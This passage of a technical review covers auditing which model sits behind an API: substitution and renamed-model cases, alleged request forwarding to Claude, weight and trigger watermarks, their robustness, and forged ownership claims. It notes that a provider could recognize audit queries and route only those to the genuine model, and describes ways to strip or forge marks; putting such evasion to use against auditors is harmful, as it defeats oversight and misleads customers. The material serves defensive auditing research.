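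Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another model. They say that this doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller's own supplier could have deceived the reseller. They did not contact the resellers, because doing so might have changed the services under test. Price had no detectable relationship with loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints.

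### Models released under a new name

Audits can also find that a model resembles another company's. Parikh found that Writer's Palmyra X5 answers much like Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B, though Bruckner says Palmyra is marketed as Writer's own in-house model. In Bruckner's data, the distance between Palmyra and a July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two halves of a single model's replies.

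This is strong evidence that the two models are related. Cogito v2.1, which its developer openly built on DeepSeek V3, was 0.268 to 0.308 from the three nearest DeepSeek models, much farther than Palmyra is from Qwen. But one-word answers aren't enough to distinguish identical weights from a lightly fine-tuned copy, and extensive training on Qwen's answers might also produce a close match. Comparing the weights would settle the question, as would a statement from Writer about how it built Palmyra. Whether building Palmyra on Qwen's open weights would be fraud depends on what Writer told its customers and on the terms of Qwen's license.

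Two disputes from 2024 ended with clearer answers. In May, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released an image-reading model called Llama3-V as their own work. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Llama3-V's weights were public, and they ran with the MiniCPM code after some variables were renamed.

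The MiniCPM team also had evidence from querying Llama3-V. The model could read characters from ancient bamboo slips held at Tsinghua, and it made some of the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The team had scanned and labeled the training images itself and had not published them, so an independently trained model was very unlikely to have learned this skill. Two of the developers apologized, and the project withdrew Llama3-V. This was misattribution, and both the outputs and the weights supported that conclusion before the apology.

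The other dispute concerned miqu, the leaked Mistral model that Xu and colleagues describe. After an anonymous user posted it, others noticed that it answered like Mistral Medium, which was then available only as a service. The resemblance alone couldn't show whether the file was a leak or a model that someone had trained on Mistral's answers. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the file was a quantized version of an old model. He also said that the copy carried a watermark, but the model was identified through his admission rather than a public test of the watermark.

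### Requests forwarded to another company

In a September 2026 report on abuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of using its Claude models to answer some of their own customers. According to the summary in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi service over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. Moonshot allegedly then showed Claude's answers to its users and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that selected users sent through outside coding assistants.

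Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and outsiders can't check its account records. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan (2026) also covered the inquiry in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. The investigation concerns user data that may have reached Anthropic, so it may not establish whether the companies misled customers about which model was answering.

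If the account is accurate, some Kimi users received answers from Claude, but it is less clear whether this was fraud. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor*, a news agency report, described the forwarding as secret. But according to 林, Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Undisclosed forwarding would be a serious misrepresentation even if Claude gave better answers, because customers would be misled about which model answered them and who received their data. One engineer at a state-owned company reportedly sent Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which then went to Claude.

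The evidence in this case came from the company that received the requests, not from an audit of Kimi's or DeepSeek's answers. An outside auditor might well have missed the forwarding. If DeepSeek forwarded only selected users' requests, an auditor whose account wasn't selected would have seen only DeepSeek's own answers, and no test of those answers could have revealed the forwarding.

Of these cases, DeepSeek's alleged selection of users comes closest to hiding a substitute, though nothing in the published accounts suggests it was meant to defeat an audit. The other providers made no known effort to recognize test queries or disguise their answers, but that may change as testing becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues found that several resellers outside their sample had begun to display "model verification passed" badges, and that some websites now offered automated checks for substitution.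 A provider that recognized an audit and sent only those queries to the genuine model could have passed every text-based test described here.

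## How is an identifying mark put into a model's weights?

The audits above relied on patterns that models acquire by accident. Someone who controls a model before its release can deliberately add a pattern that other models are very unlikely to share. Researchers described two ways to do this in 2017 and 2018, both for image classifiers. The first writes a string of bits into the weights, and a checker needs the weights to read it. The second trains the model to give planned answers to secret inputs, so a checker only needs to send those inputs to an endpoint.

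### A bit string in the weights

Training normally adjusts a model's weights w to reduce a loss E₀(w), which measures the model's errors on its task. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, added a second term:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) is large when the weights don't spell out the owner's mark, and λ sets how much this counts. To read the mark, the owner uses a secret key X, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. The owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

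sⱼ = Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

The sum sⱼ is a projection of the weights. Bit j is 1 if sⱼ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

Suppose a layer has three weights, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and the owner wants the mark to be 10. The rows of the key are (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2). The sums are −0.3 and −0.5, so the weights currently spell 00. If training moves the weights to 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, the sums become 0.2 and −0.4, and the weights spell 10. The added term is

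E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−sⱼ))

where bⱼ is the bit the owner wants. In the example, it falls from 1.33 to 1.11. Further training would keep pushing the sums away from zero, which makes the bits harder to flip by accident.

The model can carry the mark because it has far more weights than its task requires. Many settings of the weights perform about equally well, and the added term steers training toward one that also encodes the mark. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier. Its test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark. When they tied each bit to a single weight instead of a random sum of many weights, the error rose to 8.21%.

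Later designs for language models store the mark in what the model computes. *SEAL* (2025) reads up to 1,024 bits from a model's hidden states when it processes secret inputs. Checking for the mark still requires the weights, because an endpoint doesn't return hidden states.

### Secret inputs with planned answers

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) made the first kind of trigger mark described here. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and mixed them into the training data. The trained classifier gave the assigned label for all 100, while an unmarked classifier did so for only 7, about what one would expect by chance with ten possible labels. On ordinary images, the marked classifier was 93.8% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the unmarked one.

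A language model can give far more than ten answers, so each match is much stronger evidence than it would be from a model with only ten. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an owner can fine-tune a model to give the same answer, ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog"), to ten secret inputs. Each input combines random pieces of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens with the word "FINGERPRINT". The training data also includes 50 ordinary examples, which help keep the model's other behavior intact. Marking a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took less than a minute on one graphics chip.

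An owner can even insert a mark without training the model. *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts, such as the protagonist of a novel that doesn't exist. The method finds the few layers that most influence the model's answer about each fact and edits them directly.

A hidden system prompt can make a trigger mark fail, as it can with the other tests. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, marked Llama 3 8B with the hedgehog method. When they then instructed the model to answer courteously, the probability of the secret answer fell below 4%. Their own method trains the model on each secret question under many different system prompts. With this method, the probability stayed above 99% for questions made of random tokens, even with a system prompt to talk like a pirate. For questions in ordinary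 English, it averaged 83%.

### Tying the pairs together

If owners could choose any questions and answers, a dishonest one could ask a stranger's model ten ordinary questions, write down the replies, and later present the questions and replies as secret pairs. Chain & Hash removes the choice of answers by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one letter gives a completely different one.

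The owner first writes the secret questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner then computes

Hᵢ = hash(question i, all the questions, all the answers)

and uses the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, to pick the answer from the list. If the last byte for the third question is 41, the owner must train the model to give the answer at position 41. Because every calculation includes the whole set, rewording the seventh question also changes the planned answers to the other nine. Anyone who later receives the questions and the list can repeat the calculation and check that the owner didn't pick the answers by hand.

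Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if the model gives at least two of the ten planned answers. Marking usually changed benchmark scores by a percent or two, but one marked version of Llama 3 8B scored 6.2% lower on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Fitting thousands of pairs into one model

An owner may need far more than ten pairs, because a checker who sees a secret pair can pass it on. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each pair becomes public, and therefore useless, after one test. The owner might also want to put different pairs into each company's copy, so that it can tell which copy leaked.

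The number of question-answer pairs an owner can add without harming the model depends heavily on how the owner chooses the answers. If the answer to an ordinary question is a random word, the model has to learn an output to which it had assigned a very low probability, and thousands of such pairs damage its other abilities. Nasery and colleagues instead choose answers that are plausible but not the most likely. They rank the possible next tokens from most to least likely, remove tokens from the top until the removed ones have a combined probability of at least 80%, and pick one of the next three at random.

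Suppose the most likely tokens after a question have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 3%. The first three add up to 82%, so the answer will be one of the last three. In practice, the chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4% before the model was marked.

Nasery and colleagues take two precautions to limit the damage during training. They move the weights three-quarters of the way back toward their original values after each step, and they mix text generated by the original model into the training data. They embedded 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of performance. With ordinary questions and random answers, performance fell sharply beyond 256 pairs. At 1,024 pairs, with the same precautions in both cases, the model averaged 61.1 on a group of benchmarks with the new answers and 55.8 with random ones.

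### Marking every answer on one subject

A fixed pair of query and response either works or doesn't, and a small change to the model or its prompt can break it. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, instead spread the mark across a whole category of text, which in their main experiments was any text in French.

A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Normally the service's software does this while generating text, so the weights aren't involved. Gloaguen and colleagues instead train the model to behave as if that software were running whenever it writes French, and to keep its original probabilities on other text. The weights then carry a text watermark that appears only in French.

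To check a suspect endpoint, the owner asks many questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked model should use green tokens about that often. Leaving out a small correction for repeated patterns, the test statistic is

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N)

where g is the observed share of green tokens and N is the number of tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the answers contain 55% green tokens. With 100 tokens, z is 1, which is unremarkable. With 1,000 tokens it is 3.2, which an unmarked model would reach less than once in a thousand tests. With 10,000 it is 10, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. An owner with a weak signal can therefore keep asking questions until it becomes clear.

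The method detected the mark in all three models tested and never in their unmarked versions. Average benchmark scores were the same or one point lower after marking. A few individual scores fell further. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, dropped from 48% to 45% on a French benchmark and from 37% to 31% on a programming one.

This approach also lets the owner ask a new question in every test. But anyone who wants to check the count independently needs the secret key, which also lets them find the mark in any French answer.

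### The chance that an unrelated model matches

Suppose a checker tries n secret pairs, and an unrelated model gives the planned answer to each with probability p. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least k matches is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. For Adi and colleagues' classifier, with ten labels and 100 images, p is about 10%. An unrelated classifier would then match 50 or more of the labels with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴.

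Russinovich and colleagues use a p of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than the rates they measured in unmarked models. The table gives the results for ten pairs at this p and at a more cautious 1 in 100. The last column covers the case where someone has altered a marked model so much that each pair works only 30% of the time.

| Matches required out of 10 | Unrelated model passes, p = 1 in 1,000 | Unrelated model passes, p = 1 in 100 | Altered marked model passes |
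|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 230 | 85% |
| 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 8,800 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 41 million | 15% |

These false alarm rates are far below the 5% or 1% that auditors usually accept in equality tests. They are low because the owner chose improbable answers in advance.

Nasery and colleagues' answers are individually weaker evidence. An unrelated model could in the worst case give the planned answer a third of the time, since the owner picked it from only three candidates. They bound the false alarm rate for k matches out of n by

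exp[−(2/n)(k − n/3)²]

The bound is about 1 in 7,000 for ten matches out of ten, and below 10⁻⁶¹ for 600 matches out of 1,000. A large set of weak pairs can therefore give very strong evidence, even if many of them have stopped working.

The binomial formula fails if the matches depend on one another. All ten hedgehog inputs look alike and have the same answer, so an unrelated model that happened to give that answer once might well give it again. Chain & Hash reduces this problem by assigning the answers separately. Both calculations also assume that the owner fixed the pairs before seeing how the suspect model answers, which a dishonest accuser will not have done.

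### False claims of ownership

An accuser can invent a mark that is read from the weights, even after the model is trained. In the three-weight example, the first bit was 1 because the sum for the first row was positive. Reversing the signs in that row of the key makes the sum negative and the bit 0, without any change to the weights. Anyone who has the weights can choose a mark and construct a key that produces it. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, did this for Uchida and colleagues' scheme, and the invented marks matched on 100% of the bits.

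Yao and colleagues defend against forged keys by making the mark a hash of the key. An accuser who adjusts the key to fit the weights therefore changes the mark as well. With this defense, invented marks matched only about 49% of the bits, which is what guessing would give. Yao and colleagues accept a claim if at least 226 of 256 bits match, and the probability of a forgery reaching that threshold is less than 2⁻¹²⁸.

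Accusers can also fake query-based evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, searched for unusual inputs that make many independently trained models give the same wrong answer. An accuser can present such inputs as a secret mark and use them to claim that an unrelated model was copied from their own. The false claims succeeded against every scheme that followed the general procedure the researchers studied, and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

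Hashing the pairs makes forgery harder, but how much harder depends on the number of matches required. The 1 in 22,000 figure for Chain & Hash applies to a single set of questions, and an accuser could prepare many sets and show only one that works. If a model's replies to all ten questions were on the answer list, a random set would produce two matches about once in 1,500 tries, and a computer can calculate that many hashes in well under a second. Requiring all ten matches would raise the number of tries to about 10²⁴. Russinovich and colleagues call forgery without fine-tuning computationally infeasible, which is true if ten matches are required but doesn't seem to be true if two are enough.

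Adi and colleagues solve this by having the owner publish a commitment to the pairs before any dispute. A commitment hides the pairs from others and prevents the owner from changing them later. To make one, the owner can publish a hash of each pair combined with a random number, in a place that records the date. When the owner later reveals a pair and its random number, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the pair existed on that date. If that was before the suspect model appeared, the accuser can't have chosen the pairs to fit that model's answers.

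A date doesn't prevent someone from adding a second, genuine mark to a stolen model. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) added new marks to classifiers that already carried Adi and colleagues' kind of mark. With 5,000 training images and at most ten passes through the data, the new marks worked 93% to 98% of the time. In two of four tasks, the original mark's success rate fell to about half. Their own design builds the mark into the first round of training so that adding another later ruins the model's ordinary accuracy.

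Otherwise, the parties can settle the dispute by establishing whose version came first. The real owner has an earlier version that carries only the owner's mark, while the thief can produce only versions derived from it. This works between two companies that both kept good records, but it is less useful to an outsider who has to take one company's word for which version came first. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* likewise acknowledges that preventing false claims may require a trusted third party.

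### Proving a mark without revealing it

The owner usually has to reveal the secret pairs or key to prove that the mark is there. A judge who sees them could leak them, and someone who has them can train the mark away. Owners can reveal a few pairs at a time, but they eventually run out of unrevealed ones.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It lets one party prove that a calculation on secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, applied the idea to a mark that the owner reads from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. The owner proves having carried out these steps correctly:

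1. Run the secret trigger inputs through the network as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the activations there.
3. Multiply the averages by a secret projection matrix and turn each result into a 0 or a 1.
4. Compare these bits with the secret mark and confirm that few enough of them differ.

ZKROWNN keeps the owner's trigger inputs, projection matrix and mark hidden, but the verifier must see the suspect network's weights to know which network the proof is about. The method therefore doesn't help an outsider who can only send queries.

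Sheybani and colleagues tested it with 32-bit marks on two small image classifiers. The larger calculation, on a network with about 670,000 weights, took 45 seconds to prove. The proof was only about 127 bytes long and took 29 milliseconds to check, but the verifier also needed a 16-megabyte key, whose size grew with the number of public weights. A 70-billion-parameter language model has about 100,000 times as many weights, so it is hard to tell from these results whether the method would be practical there.

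Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the owner follows the protocol honestly. The verifier never sees the projection matrix, so a dishonest owner could fit one to someone else's network and then produce a valid proof about that network. Combining the proof with a dated commitment to the secret inputs would prevent this.

### Tracing a model that nobody marked

An owner who didn't mark a model before releasing it has to use a fingerprint instead. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that, like a trigger mark, is designed to show whether a suspect service runs a descendant of the owner's model. The owner needs the weights of the original model and of a few unrelated reference models, but only query access to the suspect service.

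The owner sends the suspect ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems, and has the original and the reference models calculate the probability of each token in the suspect's answers. The original should assign higher probabilities to a descendant's answers than the other models do, in a pattern that persists even though the wording varies between samples. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a signature, and the owner checks whether the suspect's signature is closest to the original's.

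Yang and colleagues tested the method on descendants of six open models, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. With a threshold fixed in advance, it was right 82% to 96% of the time. When they allowed a 3% false alarm rate, it detected about 90% of the descendants of three reasoning models but only 54% of Llama 3.1 8B's descendants. TRAP, the older method that uses optimized suffixes, detected 74% of the Llama descendants.

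These results are good for a method that needs no preparation, but a 3% false alarm rate is hundreds of times higher than the rate for two matches out of ten in Chain & Hash. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

### What a mark can prove to a suspicious outsider

To check a company's service, an institute needs secret pairs that the company doesn't know, so the institute or someone it trusts has to add the mark. A company that knew the pairs could train them into any other model, in minutes with some methods, and that model would then pass the check.

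The institute would also have to add the mark before carrying out its safety tests. Marking changes the weights, so a model marked after the tests would no longer be exactly the one the institute had tested. The company would then have to agree to deploy the marked version. That is a much larger request than asking to look at a model, and the institute cannot make it for a model that is already in use.

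If these conditions hold, the planned answers are strong evidence that the model behind the endpoint descends from the marked one, because an independently trained model would almost never give them. The institute could also convince others by publishing a commitment to the pairs before deployment and opening part of it after each test. At ten pairs a test, 24,576 pairs would last for more than 2,400 tests if the company didn't find the remaining pairs in the weights or in its records of queries.

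Missing answers are harder to interpret because the company may have replaced the model, added a system prompt that interferes with the mark, or weakened the mark through ordinary fine-tuning.

Even a perfect set of answers shows only that the model descends from the marked one. A robust mark can survive retraining that makes a model answer dangerous requests, so the institute would still need an equality test or a fragile mark to detect such a change.

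## Which signals survive fine-tuning, compression and distillation?

Companies may fine-tune a model for a new task, quantize it to save money, merge it with another model by averaging their weights, or train a smaller model on its answers. Any of these changes can weaken or erase the signal an auditor relies on, even though the company usually isn't trying to hide which model it is running.

Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all start from the original model's weights, so patterns in those weights usually survive. In distillation, the new model (the student) has its own weights and learns only from the answers of the original model (the teacher). It can pick up the teacher's style, but it inherits nothing that exists only in the teacher's weights.

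### Recognizing an altered model

The survey *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for tracing copied models on 149 versions of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The altered models came from the public site Hugging Face, so their training data and training length presumably varied a lot. For each of 1,937 pairs of models, each method had to decide whether the suspect had inherited its weights from the source.

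Two of the methods use the suspect model's weights. HuRef combines weight matrices from different parts of the model into quantities that stay the same even if someone reorders the weights. PDF calculates how widely the numbers in each layer's attention matrices vary, then compares the resulting layer-by-layer profiles between models. Fine-tuning changes these profiles very little, while independently trained models usually have quite different ones.

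The table gives the AUC for these two methods and three that only send queries. The last column covers the whole benchmark, including models with unchanged weights but different prompts or settings.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | Derivatives found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 94% |
| PDF | Weights | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99% |
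| TRAP | Queries | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 23% |
| LLMmap | Queries | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 25% |
| MMD equality test | Queries | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 36% |

An auditor who has the weights can trace a fine-tuned or compressed model almost without error, but one who can only query the model often gets results close to chance.

The inspecting institute would get better query results than these, because about half of the source models tested were pretrained models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Their answers vary more, which Shao and colleagues think weakens their fingerprints. TRAP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71 for pretrained sources, but between 0.78 and 0.89 for instruction-trained ones. An institute would normally inspect an instruction-trained model, since that is what companies offer to the public.

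The MMD test scored low because Gao and colleagues designed it to detect differences between models, while the benchmark used it to identify related ones. An AUC of 0.505 means that a fine-tuned descendant looked about as different from its source as an unrelated model did.

### Trigger marks after fine-tuning and merging

Owners have a better chance of recognizing a model later if they trained secret question-and-answer pairs into it before releasing it. In *ImF*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) put ten pairs into each of 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the hedgehog method and Chain & Hash with their own method, ImF. ImF hides the owner's identity in the word choices of an ordinary-looking answer, and a question is then written to fit that answer.

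In one test, the marked models were fine-tuned with a high learning rate on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers. In a separate test, each marked model was merged in equal parts with its unmarked original. Nearly all the pairs had worked before these changes.

| Method | Pairs working after fine-tuning, average of 15 models | Lowest and highest | Models whose mark survived merging |
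|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | 98% | 70% to 100% | 11 of 15 |
| Chain & Hash | 75% | 10% to 100% | 11 of 15 |
| ImF | 92% | 70% to 100% | 13 of 15 |

The averages hide large differences between models. After fine-tuning, all ten Chain & Hash pairs still worked in the base version of Llama 2 7B, but only five did in the chat version. In Qwen2.5 7B, eight survived in the base version and one in the instruction-trained version. Chain & Hash accepts a claim if two of the ten planned answers appear, so 13 of the 15 fine-tuned models would still pass.

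The hedgehog mark's high survival rate may have a drawback. Wu and colleagues found that models marked this way sometimes gave the secret answer to inputs that only partly resembled the secret ones, and even to ordinary questions. Later training is probably less likely to erase such a loose association, but the model is also more likely to reveal the mark by accident.

After merging, either every pair survived or none did in 44 of the 45 combinations of model and method. This is strange, because averaging a marked model with its original halves the change to the weights that carried the mark, and one would expect some pairs to fail sooner than others. Each combination has only one result, so it is hard to tell whether merging works this way or something in the experiment caused the pattern.

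### Why survival rates differ between papers

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) reports much better survival. It describes a generator that turns a description of a mark into a small set of LoRA weights that add the mark to a model. An owner can then give each customer's copy a different mark without training each one separately. Building the generator takes 25 to 120 hours on one GPU for each base model.

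They tested 300 marks on each of 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters. At full precision, at least 96% of the marks worked in every model, and at 8-bit precision at least 94% did. They also took ten working marks per model and fine-tuned the marked models for three passes through Alpaca or ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations. Of these 150 marks, 146 survived.

The two papers define survival differently. Wu and colleagues sent the secret question and checked whether the planned answer came back. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the secret question and 100 to a plain request for the fingerprint, then measured how closely each reply resembled the planned answer. They counted a mark as working if the replies to the secret question were closer on average by more than chance would explain. If a fine-tuned model gave the planned answer in only 5 of 100 replies to the secret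 question, and its other replies to both prompts were all equally unlike that answer, the mark would pass this test (the p-value is about 0.02). But an auditor who asked the secret question once would miss the mark 95% of the time.

The training also differed. The Prompt2Fingerprint tests used a common learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the ImF tests used one chosen to strain the marks. Whether a mark works also depends on how the owner adds it. Wu and colleagues found that all ten Chain & Hash pairs worked when added to Qwen2.5 7B by ordinary fine-tuning, but none did when added with LoRA, even before anyone altered the model. They say no public implementation of Chain & Hash was available, so they presumably tested their own version, which may be weaker than the original.

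An institute should therefore measure how well its marks survive on the model it has inspected, using the number of queries it expects to send. Before returning the weights, it could fine-tune and quantize some marked copies and count how many pairs still work.

### Marks that build up over many answers

Gloaguen and colleagues' method makes a model favor "green" tokens whenever it writes French. By collecting more text, the owner can still detect this signal after it weakens considerably. If fine-tuning halves the excess of green tokens, four times as much text gives the same test statistic z.

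But the mark does more harm than its designers reported. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, marked Llama 3.1 8B in the same way and asked it to write stories in French. The text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts each word, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave the original model's stories 7.8 out of 10 and the marked model's 3.7. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks in French fell only from 64% to 61%, because picking the right option doesn't require writing well. Hwang and colleagues also found that the figure reported as perplexity in the original work was a different quantity.

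The harm comes from the "watermark teacher", the version of the model that the marked model, or student, learns to imitate. Both belong to the owner here. The teacher is the original model with software that raises the score of every green token, including very unlikely ones. Suppose the best next token is red and has a probability of 90%, while the green tokens are all poor choices with a combined probability of 5%. The original strength setting multiplies the weight of each green token by about 55, which raises the chance of a green token from 5% to 74%. The teacher therefore usually picks a poor token where the original model would have picked a good one.

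A weaker boost reduces the harm but also weakens the mark. At half the original strength, perplexity was still more than twice the unmarked model's. At a quarter, the mark could no longer be reliably detected after the model had been altered.

The proposed solution is to boost only green tokens that the model already rates almost as highly as its first choice. In the example, no green token qualifies, so the teacher's probabilities stay unchanged. This marks fewer words, but an owner can compensate by asking more questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, two settings of this method raised perplexity by 2% and 4% over the original model's, with z at 17 and 32 before any alteration. Giving the same total boost to randomly chosen green tokens instead raised perplexity by 11% and 25%.

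The tests covered different temperatures and system prompts, quantization to 8 and 4 bits, removal of half the weights, and one pass of fine-tuning on French conversations. A mark counted as robust only if its average z-score stayed above 4 in every case, a level an unmarked model would exceed about three times in 100,000. Among the settings that met this standard, the new method gave the lowest perplexity on all four models tested, with a limit of up to 1,000 questions.

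### Noticing a very small change

Bai and colleagues' sensitive prompts can reveal small changes to a model, but an auditor needs the model's weights to find these prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found such prompts using only queries.

They look for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. Let g be the difference between the two tokens' scores and T the temperature. If no other token is close, the model picks the first one with probability

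P = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

If the tokens are exactly tied, P is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights raises g from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, P rises to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, P rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If g had started at 2, the same change would be undetectable at low temperature, because the model would choose the first token every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to almost any small change grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for the rest.

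Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, but two nearly tied tokens can both appear even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the calculations vary slightly from run to run. To find suitable prompts, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps any that get different replies. Out of 20,000 candidates per model, between 105 and 1,182 qualified.

The auditor then picks five of these prompts and records 50 replies to each. A later check takes only 15 queries, three per prompt. Suppose each prompt originally produced its two tokens equally often. If nothing has changed, the three new replies to a prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, and all five prompts will show this in about one check in 1,000. If a change has broken all five ties, all five prompts will show it in every check.

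Small changes often break only some of the ties, so results are less clear-cut in practice. The tests used nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. The AUC was about 0.90 overall and 0.87 for the smallest fine-tuning change, a single training step on one example. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method cost $67 to reach an AUC of 0.88.

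On commercial services, 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints had at least one suitable prompt. In an earlier trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's records confirmed one of these changes, showing that in January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. The causes of the others are less certain, because the method can't show what has changed and a new system prompt or new equipment might also trigger it. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token.

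If a prompt was nearly tied at one provider, its odds of being nearly tied at another provider of the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. The institute could therefore use its own copy to find promising prompts, but it would probably still have to try each one on the company's endpoint and record the reference replies there. Later checks would reveal only changes made after that recording, as with tracking log-probabilities over time.

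A trigger mark could help the institute interpret a change. If the secret answers still appear but the answers to the near-tied prompts have changed, the endpoint probably runs a descendant of the marked model, or the same model under new settings. If the secret answers have also disappeared, a different model becomes more likely.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Marks that an owner reads from the weights don't pass to a student, because distillation copies no weights. Trigger marks are usually lost too, because a student learns a secret answer only if the secret question is in its training data. Whoever collects that data is very unlikely to ask the marked model that question by chance.

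The benchmark results in *SoK* are compatible with this. HuRef and PDF both had a perfect AUC for distilled models, almost certainly for linking each student to the model whose weights it started from, not to its teacher. *SoK* counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits a substantial part of the other's weights. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from a Qwen model and learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1. A comparison of weights would point to Qwen, while the model's way of reasoning might point to DeepSeek.

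Habits that show up in ordinary answers are much more likely to pass to the student, because they appear throughout the training data. A text watermark can spread in the same way. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which students trained on watermarked text picked up a weaker version of the watermark. A student trained on the French answers of a model with Gloaguen and colleagues' mark would probably acquire a weak form of that mark too.

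### Making a mark that students learn

An ordinary watermark has to be strong before a student will pick it up, and a strong watermark makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues instead choose the tokens that are likely to teach a student the most about the mark. The owner doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small open model, called the proxy, stands in for it. The method works as follows:

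1. Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is green.
2. The proxy reads the same text and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The software gives each token a score based on how much training on that token should raise the proxy's tendency to write green tokens.
4. It multiplies the scores by a strength setting, adds them to the teacher's log-probabilities, and draws the next token from the result.
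5. When a suspected student appears, the owner gives it many unfinished texts, records the next token it writes after each, and counts how many are green.

The score for token t is

Δₜ = qₜ(Iₜ − L)

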